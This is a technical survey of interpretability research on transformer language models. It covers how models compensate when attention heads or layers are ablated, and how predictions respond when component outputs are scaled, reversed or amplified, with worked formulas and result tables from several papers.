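McGrath and colleagues found both patterns in their 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, each made of a subject ("Honus Wagner") and a relation ("professionally plays the sport of"). For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at the last position with its outputs on 15 other prompts, and recorded the centred logit of the token the intact model ranked first. They also recorded how much each later layer contributed to that logit before and after the replacement, keeping the divisor of the final normalisation frozen.

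McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, ablating a layer weakened the model's prediction by less than the layer itself had contributed to it. One would expect the reduction to be at least as large as that contribution, since ablation may also disrupt later layers that depend on the ablated one. In their sample prompts, ablating an attention layer caused one later attention layer to contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

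The ablation also weakened the effect of many late feed-forward layers that lower the top token's logit in the intact model. This is probably because a feed-forward layer computes its output from the current stream. If some of its neurons lower a token's logit in response to a strong signal for that token, a weaker signal activates them less, and they lower the logit less. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple case in which an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one adds $-0.7x$, for a net gain of $0.3x$. Zeroing the early component removes both terms, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. The other $0.7x$ counts as compensation, although the later component applies the same function as before to a smaller input.

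At middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating a layer that had contributed 2 logits would therefore lower the final logit by only about 0.6. Attention did more of the compensating after ablations in early layers, while at layer 23 of 32 nearly all of it came from feed-forward layers. The size of the lost contribution explained 92% of the variance in compensation at layer 23. Compensation was incomplete for every ablated layer past layer 13.

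These results concern a single logit. A layer may also write information that later layers use for other purposes. McGrath and colleagues point out that their experiment does not show whether the compensating layer replaces this information too.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Whole layers are large things to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated individual heads on one million tokens of the Pile, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They define compensation as

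$$\text{repair} = \Delta\ell - \Delta d$$

where $\Delta\ell$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token and $\Delta d$ is the change in the head's own direct contribution to it. If a head contributed 0.5 and its ablation lowers the logit by 0.2, then the repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Ablating many of the heads in the later layers of the tested Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models led to some compensation, but usually not enough to restore the logit. The compensation also varied widely between tokens. Ablating the same head in Pythia 410M lowered the logit by the head's full contribution on some tokens and raised it above its original value on others. For one head with a sizeable contribution, the drop in the logit had no clear relation to the contribution. An average such as McGrath and colleagues' 70% is therefore a poor guide to the effect on a given token.

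Rushing and Nanda traced part of the compensation to individual neurons in the last feed-forward layer. In Llama 7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons replaced at least 10% of the ablated head's contribution on more than 40% of the tokens where that head contributed most. In Pythia 160M, the most helpful neuron typically lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation, as the erasure account predicts. The layer as a whole usually raised that logit, so measuring only whole layers would have missed the erasure.

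The neurons that compensate for a removed component vary with the text. After one head in Pythia 160M was ablated, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Besides the few neurons with large responses, around 40% of the neurons in the layer changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out.

### Repair through normalisation

Compensation occurred even for some heads with no attention or feed-forward layer after them. In Pythia's parallel layout, only the final normalisation follows a head in the last block. Rushing and Nanda derived how much of a removed head's effect this normalisation can restore on its own.

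Let $x$ be the final stream, $\sigma$ its divisor and $w$ the unembedding vector of the correct token, so that $\ell = w \cdot x/\sigma$. (For LayerNorm, this folds the subtraction of the mean into the weights and leaves out the bias.) The ablation changes the head's output by $\Delta h$ and the divisor to $\sigma'$. With $\Delta d = w \cdot \Delta h/\sigma$, the new logit is

$$\ell' = \frac{w \cdot (x + \Delta h)}{\sigma'} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,(\ell + \Delta d)$$

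Subtracting $\ell$ gives their formula:

$$\Delta\ell = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\ell + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta d$$

Subtracting $\Delta d$ as well leaves the repair, which simplifies to

$$\text{repair} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)(\ell + \Delta d)$$

The second bracket is what remains of the logit without the head. A smaller divisor magnifies that remainder, so the normalisation offsets the loss of the head only when the rest of the model already favours the correct token. Even a small change in the divisor can have a noticeable effect. If the token leads a rival by 10 logits, one of which comes from the head, a ratio of 1.02 between the old and new divisors restores 0.02 × 9 = 0.18 logits, or 18% of the head's contribution.

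Whether the divisor shrinks depends on direction. Write $q$ for the final stream without the head's output $h$. Zeroing the head lowers the squared length by

$$\lVert q + h\rVert^2 - \lVert q\rVert^2 = 2\,q\cdot h + \lVert h\rVert^2$$

This is positive unless the head writes fairly strongly against the rest of the stream. Resample ablation replaces $h$ with another vector, which adds its own length, so the stream shrinks less reliably. Rushing and Nanda's counts fit this. They examined the 2% of tokens where one last-layer head in Pythia 160M contributed most. The divisor shrank on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zeroing. Zeroing another head in that layer could raise the correct token's logit even where the head had been contributing to it. However, they chose both heads as clear examples, and the three methods changed the divisor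 by similar amounts for one head in GPT-2 small.

Their estimate of the overall importance of normalisation, about 30%, is an average across tokens of the repair from normalisation divided by the head's direct contribution. The paper's introduction instead presents it as a possible share of all compensation. They limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 before averaging because some values were extreme. They acknowledge that the same average could arise if normalisation more than restored the contribution on 30% of tokens and did nothing on the rest. They treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters.

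On narrower tasks, normalisation seems to matter less. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, altered neurons that four chat models use to judge statements true or false, and attributed at most 4.5% of the later responses they checked to normalisation. They replaced activations with values from an opposite statement, which is less likely to shorten the stream than zeroing is. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, backup heads in GPT-2 small kept about 80% of their increase in importance when the researchers froze the normalisation divisors. Researchers who zero a component on ordinary text have more reason to suspect normalisation.

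### Backup heads

The best-studied case of compensation between heads is the gift-recipient task in GPT-2 small. Three heads called name movers attend to the correct name and raise its logit. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that zeroing all three lowers the correct name's lead over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. The combined direct contribution of eight backup heads, which earlier researchers had identified, rises from 0.57 to 1.68.

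Two further tests show that the backups cause the recovery. Zeroing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. When the researchers zeroed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by 0.57 logits more than when they zeroed the name movers alone. That is about half of the 1.11 logits that the backups had added, which suggests that other components responded when the backups could not.

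The paper also proves that measurements on the intact model, even combined with removing heads one at a time, cannot always identify a backup head. A perfectly idle backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activations, gradients and single-removal effects, and differ only after the primary heads are removed. The real backups contribute 0.57 logits in the intact model, so they are not perfectly idle, but only removing the name movers can show how much the backups would contribute without them.

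### An account of the whole response

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured all of these responses together on the same task. Their score $m$ is the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. They zeroed retrieval heads, which attend to the correct name and raise its logit, and divided the result into five quantities:

- $D$, the deficit, is the direct contribution to $m$ that the zeroed heads used to make.
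- $H$, the harm, is the fall in $m$ at the output.
- $R$, the release, is the reduction in the work of copy-suppression heads.
- $B$, the backup response, is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and feed-forward layers.
- $N$ is the change in $m$ that comes from the final normalisation.

Copy-suppression heads are attention heads that perform erasure. They attend back to a name the model is about to predict and lower its logit. When the retrieval heads no longer promote the name, the copy-suppression heads suppress it less.

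Gupta and colleagues calculate every contribution with the original divisor, so the change in the score is the sum of the parts, $\Delta m = -D + R + B + N$. Since $H = -\Delta m$,

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

Evidence for any particular mechanism comes from the sizes of the terms, because the equation itself holds by definition, apart from a tiny numerical residual.

In GPT-2 XL, zeroing the ten strongest retrieval heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. The backup response supplied 0.51 and the release 0.32, leaving about 0.14 for normalisation. The copy-suppression heads reduced the correct name's lead by 0.41 logits in the intact model, so their release was already close to its maximum. When Gupta and colleagues zeroed twenty or more heads, the backup response was at least twice the release.

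In a further experiment on the Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output only from the input of selected later heads, while every other component still received it. The copy-suppression heads suppressed less, so they respond to the retrieved signal directly. The backup heads, which had responded to full ablation, hardly changed, so whatever triggers them must pass through other components first.

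### Less repair in larger models

The Pythia models can be compared across sizes because they were all trained on the same data in the same order. Zeroing ten heads removes more logits in some models than in others, so Gupta and colleagues compared the models at an equal deficit of 0.5 logits, interpolating between neighbouring ablations. In Pythia 410M, the responses restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than the model had lost. In Pythia 12B, they restored about 0.12 logits, leaving a loss of about 0.38.

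A second experiment used 2,000 new prompts and a deficit of roughly 0.8 logits. The last column of the table gives the harm when the researchers held both the main backup heads and the copy-suppression heads at their original outputs.

| Pythia model | Deficit $D$ | Release $R$ | Backup $B$ | Normalisation $N$ | Harm $H$ | Harm without the selected responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
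| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models lost none of the deficit at the output, while the three larger ones lost more than half of it. This looks more like an abrupt change between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters than a steady decline, but six models, each trained once, are not enough evidence to be sure.

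The table also complicates the paper's explanation, which attributes much of the difference to copy suppression. Pythia 410M has about 1.1 logits of suppression that can be released, and Pythia 12B has only 0.2. But releasing suppression contributed nothing in the 1B and 1.4B models, where backup heads made up the whole deficit. In the 1B model, a single head supplied at least 90% of the positive attention response.

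Larger models still have useful backups. In Pythia 12B, the attention heads' net response was only 0.07 logits, yet holding the 34 main responders at their original outputs increased the harm by 0.30. Gupta and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that other heads may have changed in the wrong direction and cancelled most of the benefit. In Pythia 2.8B, harm without the selected responses reached twice the deficit, so the damage must have disrupted other components.

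Part of the apparent decline in release could come from selecting two copy-suppression heads at every model size, although the largest model has many more heads than the smallest. If suppression is spread across more heads in large models, some of its release would count as backup. This could change the split between $R$ and $B$, but not the harm.

The same trend appeared when Gupta and colleagues damaged the retrieval heads by storing their weights as 4-bit integers. The share of the deficit that reached the output rose overall from 0.55 in Pythia 410M to 0.91 in Pythia 12B, and from 0.41 to 0.98 between the smallest and largest models they tested from the older OPT family. All of this evidence comes from a single task with templated sentences and one-token names, and the size comparisons cover only model families from 2022 and 2023, up to 12 billion parameters. It is not known whether recent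 models compensate even less, or compensate differently on other tasks.

### Why models compensate

It is odd that removing a component can change a model's predictions so little, since nobody removes components during ordinary use. The researchers who first described backup heads in GPT-2 small suspected that dropout was the cause, because it trains a network not to rely on any one part. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without any dropout, and they say this disproves the hypothesis. Their result shows that compensation does not require dropout, but dropout might still strengthen it. This could be tested directly on the two versions of Pythia 160M that Stolfo and colleagues compared, only one of which was trained with dropout.

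McGrath and colleagues suggest another explanation, that training itself sometimes breaks components. A bad update could disable a head for a while, and a network with backups would then lose less performance. They call this conjecture, and there is no direct evidence for it so far.

Rushing and Nanda favour iterative inference as the explanation, in which each layer reduces the error remaining in the residual stream's current prediction. If one head has already copied the correct name into the stream, later heads that can do the same have no error left to correct. If the first head is removed, the error remains and the later heads can correct it. Compensation would then be a side effect of ordinary processing, and training would not need to have prepared the model for damage.

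Rushing and Nanda found some support for iterative inference. When they gave the backup heads in GPT-2 small the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backup heads also moved names. They also tested whether a head contributes less when its output is fed back into its own input, as iterative inference predicts. One head in GPT-2 medium did, but others contributed more. In Rushing and Nanda's experience, other components do not seem to compensate for the loss of some basic kinds of head, such as induction heads.

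Gupta and colleagues found that deleting the name movers' output from the backups' input alone did not activate the backups. This also counts against the simplest version, in which the backups are inactive because they respond directly to that output in the stream. The effect could still be indirect, with an intermediate component passing on the information that the name is already in place.

Erasure may need a separate explanation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* finds that the outputs of neighbouring layers point in somewhat opposite directions on average, with a cosine of about −0.2, while those of more distant layers do not. Some cancellation is therefore normal in an undamaged model. Gupta and colleagues propose that copy suppression corrects an overshoot. In the four smaller Pythia models, the correct name's lead over the other name, read from the stream with the logit lens,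 rises above its final value in the later layers and then falls, but in the two largest it never overshoots. Suppression and overshoot also tended to develop together during training. The hypothesis depends on the choice of measure, however, because the overshoot disappears when the correct name is compared with the average of all other tokens instead of the other name.

### Does compensation grow in proportion to the damage?

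The self-repair function in the toy model is a switch. It adds nothing while $x = u$ and the full $u$ after any change, however small. If real compensation worked like this, halving a component's output would trigger as large a response as zeroing it. A gradual version is

$$f = \beta u - \gamma x$$

Erasure has β = 0 and γ = 1. When β = γ = 1, the later component is a backup that contributes nothing in the intact model and replaces exactly what is missing at any scale factor. Both responses are linear in the scale factor, so a linear response alone does not distinguish erasure from a backup.

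Ahmad and colleagues have the most detailed test. In each of four chat models they found one or two neurons that carry just over half of the total effect behind a true-or-false verdict. For a statement on which such a neuron has activation $a$, and a matched statement of the opposite kind on which it has $a'$, they set the activation to

$$v = \frac{a + a'}{2} - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(a' - a)$$

At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its original value, at λ = −1 it has the value it takes on the opposite statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between the two. For each λ, the experiment measured how much each of 81 later neurons and other directions contributed to the original verdict.

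For 68 of the 81, the contribution changed reliably and almost linearly with the dose. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to three doses, and it predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of the response's range. In 52 cases, the later direction worked against the altered neurons and contributed more as their signal weakened. These changes did not require a switch. For example, one neuron in Gemma 2 9B went from −2.1 logits in the intact model to +3.9 at the strongest dose, because a neuron that opposes a "true" signal will also oppose a "false" one. The responses levelled off beyond λ = −1, which is outside the range of normal activations.

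Zeroing a neuron can correspond to almost any value of λ. If a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, setting it to zero is equivalent to λ = −2 for the true statement, which is well past a full reversal, and λ = 2 for the false one, which exaggerates the neuron's usual signal. Some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed might come from such differences in λ.

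Ahmad and colleagues conclude that compensation is the release of an opposition already present in the intact model. This fits erasure and copy suppression better than it fits backup heads. Ahmad's team reports that seven of the ten heads it could test in GPT-2 small's gift-recipient circuit follow the same straight-line law, and that all seven contribute more as the signal weakens. But *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that the backup heads already support the correct name by 0.57 logits in total before any damage, so their response may well be gradual without being the release of an opposition. In the toy notation, such heads have a β larger than γ.

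Other evidence for proportionality is more scattered. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) cites earlier research as finding that a layer's correction of the previous layer scales with the previous layer's output. When Rushing and Nanda fed a head in GPT-2 medium its own output at one, three or five times the normal size, the head's contribution fell in proportion to the amount they added.

Suppression heads cannot release more than they suppress, so repair eventually stops growing in proportion to the deficit. In Pythia 410M, repair came to about 110% of the deficit when the deficit was 0.5 logits, but about 80% when Gupta and colleagues zeroed ten heads, by which point almost no suppression remained. A model can therefore look less able to compensate when the damage is strong than when it is weak.

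Most of these tests changed single neurons or removed whole heads one after another. Gupta and colleagues weakened some heads partially, but only to reach a chosen deficit. Their accounting would work equally well at every scale factor, so one could scale the same retrieval heads from 1 down to 0 in small steps and record $R$, $B$ and $N$ at each step to see whether any of them has a threshold.

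## How predictions respond to gradual scaling

Zeroing a component compares predictions at only two scaling factors, α = 1 and α = 0. The comparison shows how much the prediction changed overall, but not whether it changed steadily or mostly within a narrow range of α. Intermediate factors can distinguish these cases. Factors above 1 amplify the component's output and negative factors reverse its sign, so they test effects that zeroing cannot.

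Multiplying a component's output by α attenuates it when α is between 0 and 1, amplifies it when α is above 1, and reverses its direction when α is below 0. When α = −1, the output keeps its size but points the opposite way, which moves the residual stream twice as far from its original value as zeroing does.

### Four shapes of response curve

The table gives an example of each common shape. The first two results columns show token A's logit in the three-token model, with the divisor of the final normalisation frozen in the first and recomputed in the second. The last two columns come from the examples below.

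| α | Linear: A's logit, divisor frozen | Saturating: A's logit, divisor live | Threshold: attention weight | Rise-then-fall: probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 1.26 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.57 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 3.92 | 2.63 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 5.49 | 2.72 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 7.06 | 2.76 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

With the divisor frozen, a last-layer component has a linear curve. Earlier components can also have nearly linear curves if later components respond in proportion, and most of the later components that Ahmad and colleagues tested did.

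Curves saturate when something limits the response. For example, the live normalisation keeps A's logit below 2.83, softmax keeps a probability below 1, and a neuron that is already off can't be turned off any further.

Attention can turn a steady change into a sudden one. Suppose a later head chooses between two tokens, and the first scores 5 points less than the second. An earlier component at full strength adds 10 points to the first token's score. Ignoring any change in the normalisation, softmax gives the first token a weight of

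$$A(\alpha) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(10\alpha - 5)}}$$

The score rises evenly with α, but about three-quarters of the change in weight happens between α = 0.3 and α = 0.7.

Feed-forward neurons also produce thresholds. GPT-2's neurons use the GELU function, which is close to zero for clearly negative inputs and close to the input itself for clearly positive ones. If scaling an earlier component raises a neuron's input from −2 at α = 0 to 2 at α = 1, the neuron's output stays between −0.17 and 0 until α = 0.5 and then climbs to 1.95. This bends the curve, but the bend becomes a step only if something stops the climb, such as a second neuron with the opposite output vector.

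In most models these thresholds are steep stretches of a continuous curve. Mixture-of-experts models are an exception because they send each token to a few of many feed-forward networks, and a tiny change in the residual stream can change which networks process the token.

The rise-then-fall column describes a last-layer component that promotes two tokens at once. With the divisor frozen, the logits are 2 + 2α for the correct answer, 5 for a rival that the component doesn't affect, and −4 + 4α for a third token. The rival leads in the unaltered model. The correct answer leads from α = 1.5 to α = 3, and then the third token overtakes it because the component promotes that token twice as strongly. Recomputing an RMSNorm divisor would change the probabilities but not these flip points.

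This behaviour is general. If token $t$'s logit has a constant slope $s_t$, its probability changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp_t}{d\alpha} = p_t\,(s_t - \bar s), \qquad \bar s = \sum_u p_u s_u$$

A token gains probability while its slope is above the average $\bar s$. The average grows with α, at a rate equal to the variance of the slopes. A token's probability can therefore rise and then fall, but it can't rise again. Amplifying a helpful component will eventually lower the correct token's probability, unless that is the token the component promotes most.

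Amplification can also shrink the rest of the stream when the next layer normalises its input. Suppose a group of heads adds a vector of length 1 to a stream whose other contents are perpendicular to it and have length 10. Scaling the vector by α = 18 gives the whole stream a length of 20.6, so normalisation reduces the other contents to about half their usual size.

### Slope and removal

The difference between two points on a smooth curve is the accumulated slope between them. For any output measure $f$,

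$$f(1) - f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

A researcher who knows only the slope at α = 1 can estimate the effect of zeroing by assuming that the slope stays constant down to α = 0. The estimate is exact for a linear curve, but rarely for others.

In the three-token example, A's logit has a slope of 0.48 at α = 1, but zeroing the component lowers the logit by 1.09. The slope rises to 1.00 at α = 0.5 and 2.02 at α = 0, because the normalisation damps the component less as the stream vector gets shorter. Averaging the slopes at α = 0.25 and α = 0.75 gives 1.07, within 2% of the actual drop.

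The slope can underestimate or overestimate the effect of removal. In the attention example, the slope at α = 1 is only 0.07, but removal lowers the weight by 0.99. If the first token had trailed by 10 points instead of 5, its weight at α = 1 would be 0.50 and the slope 2.5, although removal could lower the weight by no more than 0.50. The slope underestimates the effect about 15-fold in the first case and overestimates it fivefold in the second.

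The slope can even give the wrong sign for the change in loss. In the three-token example, if C is the true next token, the slope predicts that zeroing will lower the loss by 0.10, but zeroing raises it by 0.05.

KL divergence needs special care because it is zero at α = 1 and can't go lower. Its slope there is zero for every component, including the most important ones. For small changes it grows with the square of the change:

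$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(\alpha - 1)^2\,\mathrm{Var}_p(s)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_p(s)$ is the variance of the logits' slopes at α = 1, weighted by the original probabilities. While this approximation holds, halving a component's output costs a quarter as much as removing it.

### Ranking heads by slope

Measuring slopes is much cheaper than zeroing heads one at a time, because a single forward and backward pass through the model gives the slope for every head. Michel and colleagues (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, used this to decide which heads to prune. They multiplied each head's output by a mask variable $\xi_h$, which is the same as α, and scored the head by

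$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

evaluated at $\xi_h = 1$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. After normalising the scores within each layer, they sorted all the heads of a translation model and of BERT, an early language model, and removed them in order.

Taking the absolute value prevents the cancellation that occurred with signed changes in loss in the three-token example. When A and B are each the true token half the time, the absolute slopes average 0.60, still well below the 1.02 that zeroing gave.

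A score can rank heads well even if it poorly estimates the effect of removing them. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) compared three ways of choosing heads to prune. Its own score, which adds up slopes along a path, performed about as well as the single-slope score and much better than ranking heads by how much accuracy the model lost without each one. Accuracy is probably too coarse a measure, since removing one head changes few answers.

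Pruning research still builds on the 2019 score. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) proves an upper bound on the loss from pruning, with a first-order term based on these scores and a quadratic term. It also combines the score with the entropy of each head's attention weights, because heads that focus on one token can have scores similar to those of heads that spread their attention widely.

For finding the components behind a particular behaviour, a more general method called attribution patching has largely taken over. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes it as a standard tool for finding circuits. In the form that *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* gives, the estimated effect of replacing component $c$'s output on prompt $x$ with its output on prompt $x'$ is

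$$\hat e_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_c}$$

where $L$ is the chosen output measure and the slope comes from the original prompt. Putting zero in place of $a_c(x')$ gives $-a_c^\top\,\partial L/\partial a_c$, which is the slope with respect to the mask variable with its sign reversed. The older head score is therefore attribution patching with a zero replacement, apart from the absolute value and the averaging.

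### Knowledge neurons and integrated gradients

Integrated gradients address the problem of a misleading slope at α = 1 by using slopes from the whole path. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, applied the method to single feed-forward neurons in a model that fills in masked words. If $\bar w_i$ is a neuron's original activation and $P$ is the probability of the correct answer, the neuron's score is

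$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_i) = \bar w_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w_i)}{\partial w_i}\,d\alpha$$

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" raised each neuron's activation from 0 to its original value in steps and added up the slopes of the correct answer's probability. Neurons that scored above a threshold became candidates for "knowledge neurons", the paper's term for neurons thought to express particular facts.

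For one neuron scaled alone, the integral equals $P(\bar w_i) - P(0)$, the drop in probability when the neuron is zeroed. Computing the integral in steps therefore approximates a value that one run with the neuron zeroed would give exactly. The method saves work when a researcher scales many neurons together and gets a score for each from the same gradients.

These scores add up to the effect of zeroing the whole group, but a neuron's score can differ from the effect of zeroing it alone. Suppose the output is the product of two neurons, each with an activation of 1. Scaling both together gives each a score of 0.5, but zeroing either one reduces the output from 1 to 0.

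Newer methods usually score connections throughout the model instead of isolated neurons. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), for example, locates the relevant connections with edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) before editing facts in language models. It uses this method because a fully active neuron can have a slope near zero even when the output depends on it.

EAP-IG averages the slope over points on a path between two prompts. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes this path as a straight line between the prompts' input embeddings, so every component changes along the way. The average is less likely than a single slope to miss an important connection, but it is not the exact integral for any one component. Computing that integral would require changing only that component's output.

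Other researchers have changed the path or the estimate. *EAP-GP* (2025) argues that a straight path can still pass through flat regions, and uses the model's gradients to choose a path intended to avoid them. *When Attribution Patching Lies* adds a second-order correction, which accounts for how the slope changes. For A's logit in the three-token example, a standard correction of this kind raises the estimated loss from 0.48 to 0.82, still below the true 1.09.

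Slopes in deep networks can also fluctuate rapidly between nearby inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this a more serious failure than saturation and describes averaging over slightly noisy inputs as a remedy. A researcher studying only a few components can avoid all these approximations by scaling each one and plotting the result.

### Reversing and amplifying a few heads

In *From Concepts to Components*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025) scaled small groups of attention heads that they associated with a concept. They represented the concept as a vector, selected the heads whose outputs had the highest average cosine similarity to it, and multiplied those heads' outputs by a single factor.

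The vector for the concept "French" came from a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal vectors into many directions that people can often interpret. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, the five selected attention heads were all in the later layers. Multiplying their outputs by −1 reduced the share of French answers to 3,188 French questions from 85.35% to 1.66%, and the model answered in English instead. Steering with the autoencoder's vector reduced the share to 3.98% at best, after a search over steering strengths.

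This is a large effect from five of the model's 208 heads, but the figures compare only α = 1 and α = −1. If the logits changed linearly with α, zeroing the heads would shift them half as far as reversing them, which might or might not be enough to change the language. Reversal can also do more than remove a concept. When Su and colleagues reversed the five heads for "San Francisco" and asked for five cities in California, the model listed New York City and London.

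They also amplified five heads associated with mathematical reasoning and measured accuracy on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Factor | Original accuracy (%) | Accuracy after scaling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.4 | 84.61 | 85.44 |
| Gemma 7B | 1.2 | 54.36 | 56.71 |

The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, so the gains amount to 11 more correct answers for Llama and 31 for Gemma. Su and colleagues give no error bars. If we treat the problems as a random sample, Llama's original score has a standard error of about one percentage point, which is larger than its gain. Llama's score on MBPP+, a programming benchmark, fell by 1.8 points when the same heads were amplified.

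The choice of factors and heads adds to the uncertainty. Su and colleagues found the two factors by grid search. If they searched on the test problems, picking the best of several noisy scores would produce a small gain even without a real effect. They built the reasoning vector from 100 GSM8K prompts without subtracting an average over other text, so it may contain much that is common to all prompts, and the heads that match it may not be specific to reasoning.

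Amplifying the heads' output by a factor of 10,000, chosen from 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, made Gemma 2 repeat the concept in its answers. A factor this large could make that output much larger than the rest of the residual stream. The prediction would then depend almost entirely on the output's direction, as in the normalisation limit derived earlier, and would hardly change as the text grew longer.

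But this explanation depends on where the scaling factor is applied. Su and colleagues define it as multiplying the vector that each head adds to the stream, and say this is equivalent to scaling the output-projection weights. The two differ in Gemma 2, which normalises the attention layer's output after that projection. The paper does not mention this normalisation, so it is unclear which version the experiment used.

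In the earlier example, where two heads contribute (3, 0) and (0, 4), the effect of scaling depends heavily on whether it is applied before or after normalisation. Multiplying the first head's normalised share of 0.85 by 10,000 would give about 8,500. Multiplying its output by 10,000 before normalisation would raise its share only to 1.41 and reduce the second head's share almost to zero. The layer's output would then stay at its ordinary length, and factors of 100 and 10,000 would have nearly the same effect.

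Reversal is much less sensitive to whether the factor is applied before or after normalisation. With a factor of −1, both positions give (−0.85, 1.13) in the example. If the two heads' outputs overlapped in direction, reversing one before normalisation would change the length of the sum and so both heads' shares, but usually by a modest amount. The result for French therefore depends on the position much less than the repetition does.

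### Amplification until the model collapses

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Anchor*, measured a response that rises and then falls. They gave multimodal models, which take images as well as text, prompts in which the image and the text supported different answers, with an instruction to follow one of the two sources. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they identified attention heads that shifted the prediction towards the instructed source and scaled the outputs of the top 30 at the instruction's tokens.

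Amplification made the model follow the instruction on some prompts where the unaltered model had followed the wrong source. As the coefficient increased, the share of these prompts on which the model followed the instruction rose from zero by around 60 percentage points, then levelled off. Amplifying 30 random heads had a smaller effect. At a coefficient of 18, the share dropped back to nearly zero.

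The score is close to zero at both ends of the curve, but for different reasons. At α = 1 the model gives the answer from the wrong source, and at α = 18 it no longer functions properly. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to damaged language ability. They ran general text benchmarks only with the heads zeroed, so the coefficient at which this ability starts to decline is uncertain. Measuring the KL divergence on unrelated prompts at each coefficient would help to find it.

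The steady rise is also consistent with the model switching its answer abruptly on each prompt. Each prompt has its own flip point, and the score measures how many prompts have passed theirs. If the flip points range from α = 2 to α = 8, the average rises smoothly over that range.

The rising part of the curve can't simply be extended down to zero either, because Zhang and colleagues zeroed heads on prompts where the model had originally followed the instruction. Removing the top 40 heads reduced the share by around 60%. A curve from α = 0 to α = 18 for a fixed set of prompts would show whether the same heads respond evenly to weakening and strengthening.

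### Thresholds inside feed-forward layers

Scaling an earlier component's output can switch a feed-forward layer's neurons on or off by changing their inputs, but scaling the layer's own output can't, because the layer has already computed their activations. Two papers from 2026 examine how these neurons switch.

In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) studied the 3,072 neurons in GPT-2 Small's last feed-forward layer on 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Many behaved almost like on-off switches. He found seven neurons that were usually on and one that was usually off. The latter, neuron 2,123, fired on 94.7% of the tokens where all seven were off but only 0.5% of those where all seven were on.

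He then zeroed the whole layer's output and grouped the tokens by how many of the seven neurons had fired.

| Number firing | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Increase (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 7.7 | 43.3 | 0.414 |
| 2 | 12.2 | 16.1 | 31.6 | 0.315 |
| 4 | 19.5 | 23.3 | 19.1 | 0.238 |
| 6 | 49.3 | 56.5 | 14.7 | 0.206 |
| 7 | 39.5 | 43.5 | 10.1 | 0.212 |

The damage varies about fourfold in perplexity but only twofold in KL divergence, so the size of the contrast again depends on the measure. The damage also changes gradually from group to group, although the individual neurons act almost like switches. The length of the layer's output may explain part of the variation. The output was 2.8 times as long on tokens where none of the seven neurons fired as on tokens where all of them did, so zeroing removed a larger vector when none fired.

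Balogh describes the layer as making on-off decisions about graded signals. To test this, he used eight of its neurons to predict whether each token was in the quarter that received the most non-linear processing. The predictions were 79.2% accurate using only whether each neuron was on, and 78.8% accurate using the exact activations. Always answering "no" would be right 75% of the time, so this is weaker support than it seems. The exact activations were better at predicting the length of the layer's output, explaining 36% of the variance against 22% for the on-off pattern, so their size carries information that the on-off pattern lacks.

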